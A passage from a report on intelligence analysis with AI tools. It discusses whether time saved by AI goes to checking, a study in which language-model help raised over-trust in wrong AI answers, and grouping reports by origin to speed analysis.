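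Neither ICD 203 nor ICD 206 reserves the saved time for this checking. Managers may use it to publish more or to shorten deadlines, and participants in SCSP's workshops welcomed AI partly because drafts could reach policymakers sooner. A manager who wanted the checking done would have to schedule it and ask to see a record of the result.

Tools can also make the check faster, but some encourage too much trust. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), participants judged AI-generated answers, 30% of which were wrong. Some had only the original document, while others also had automated help in finding or summarising the evidence. Both kinds of help made participants faster than the document alone, and help from a language model saved the most time. But participants with the language model's help also trusted the answers more and accepted more of them, so an agency that compared these tools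 only on time saved would choose the one that increased trust the most.

Grouping reports by origin is a safer way to save time, because it shows how the evidence is related and leaves the analyst to assess it. If the 40 reports came from nine origins, the analyst could read one from each in 54 minutes. This works only if collectors and software have recorded the origins before the crisis begins.
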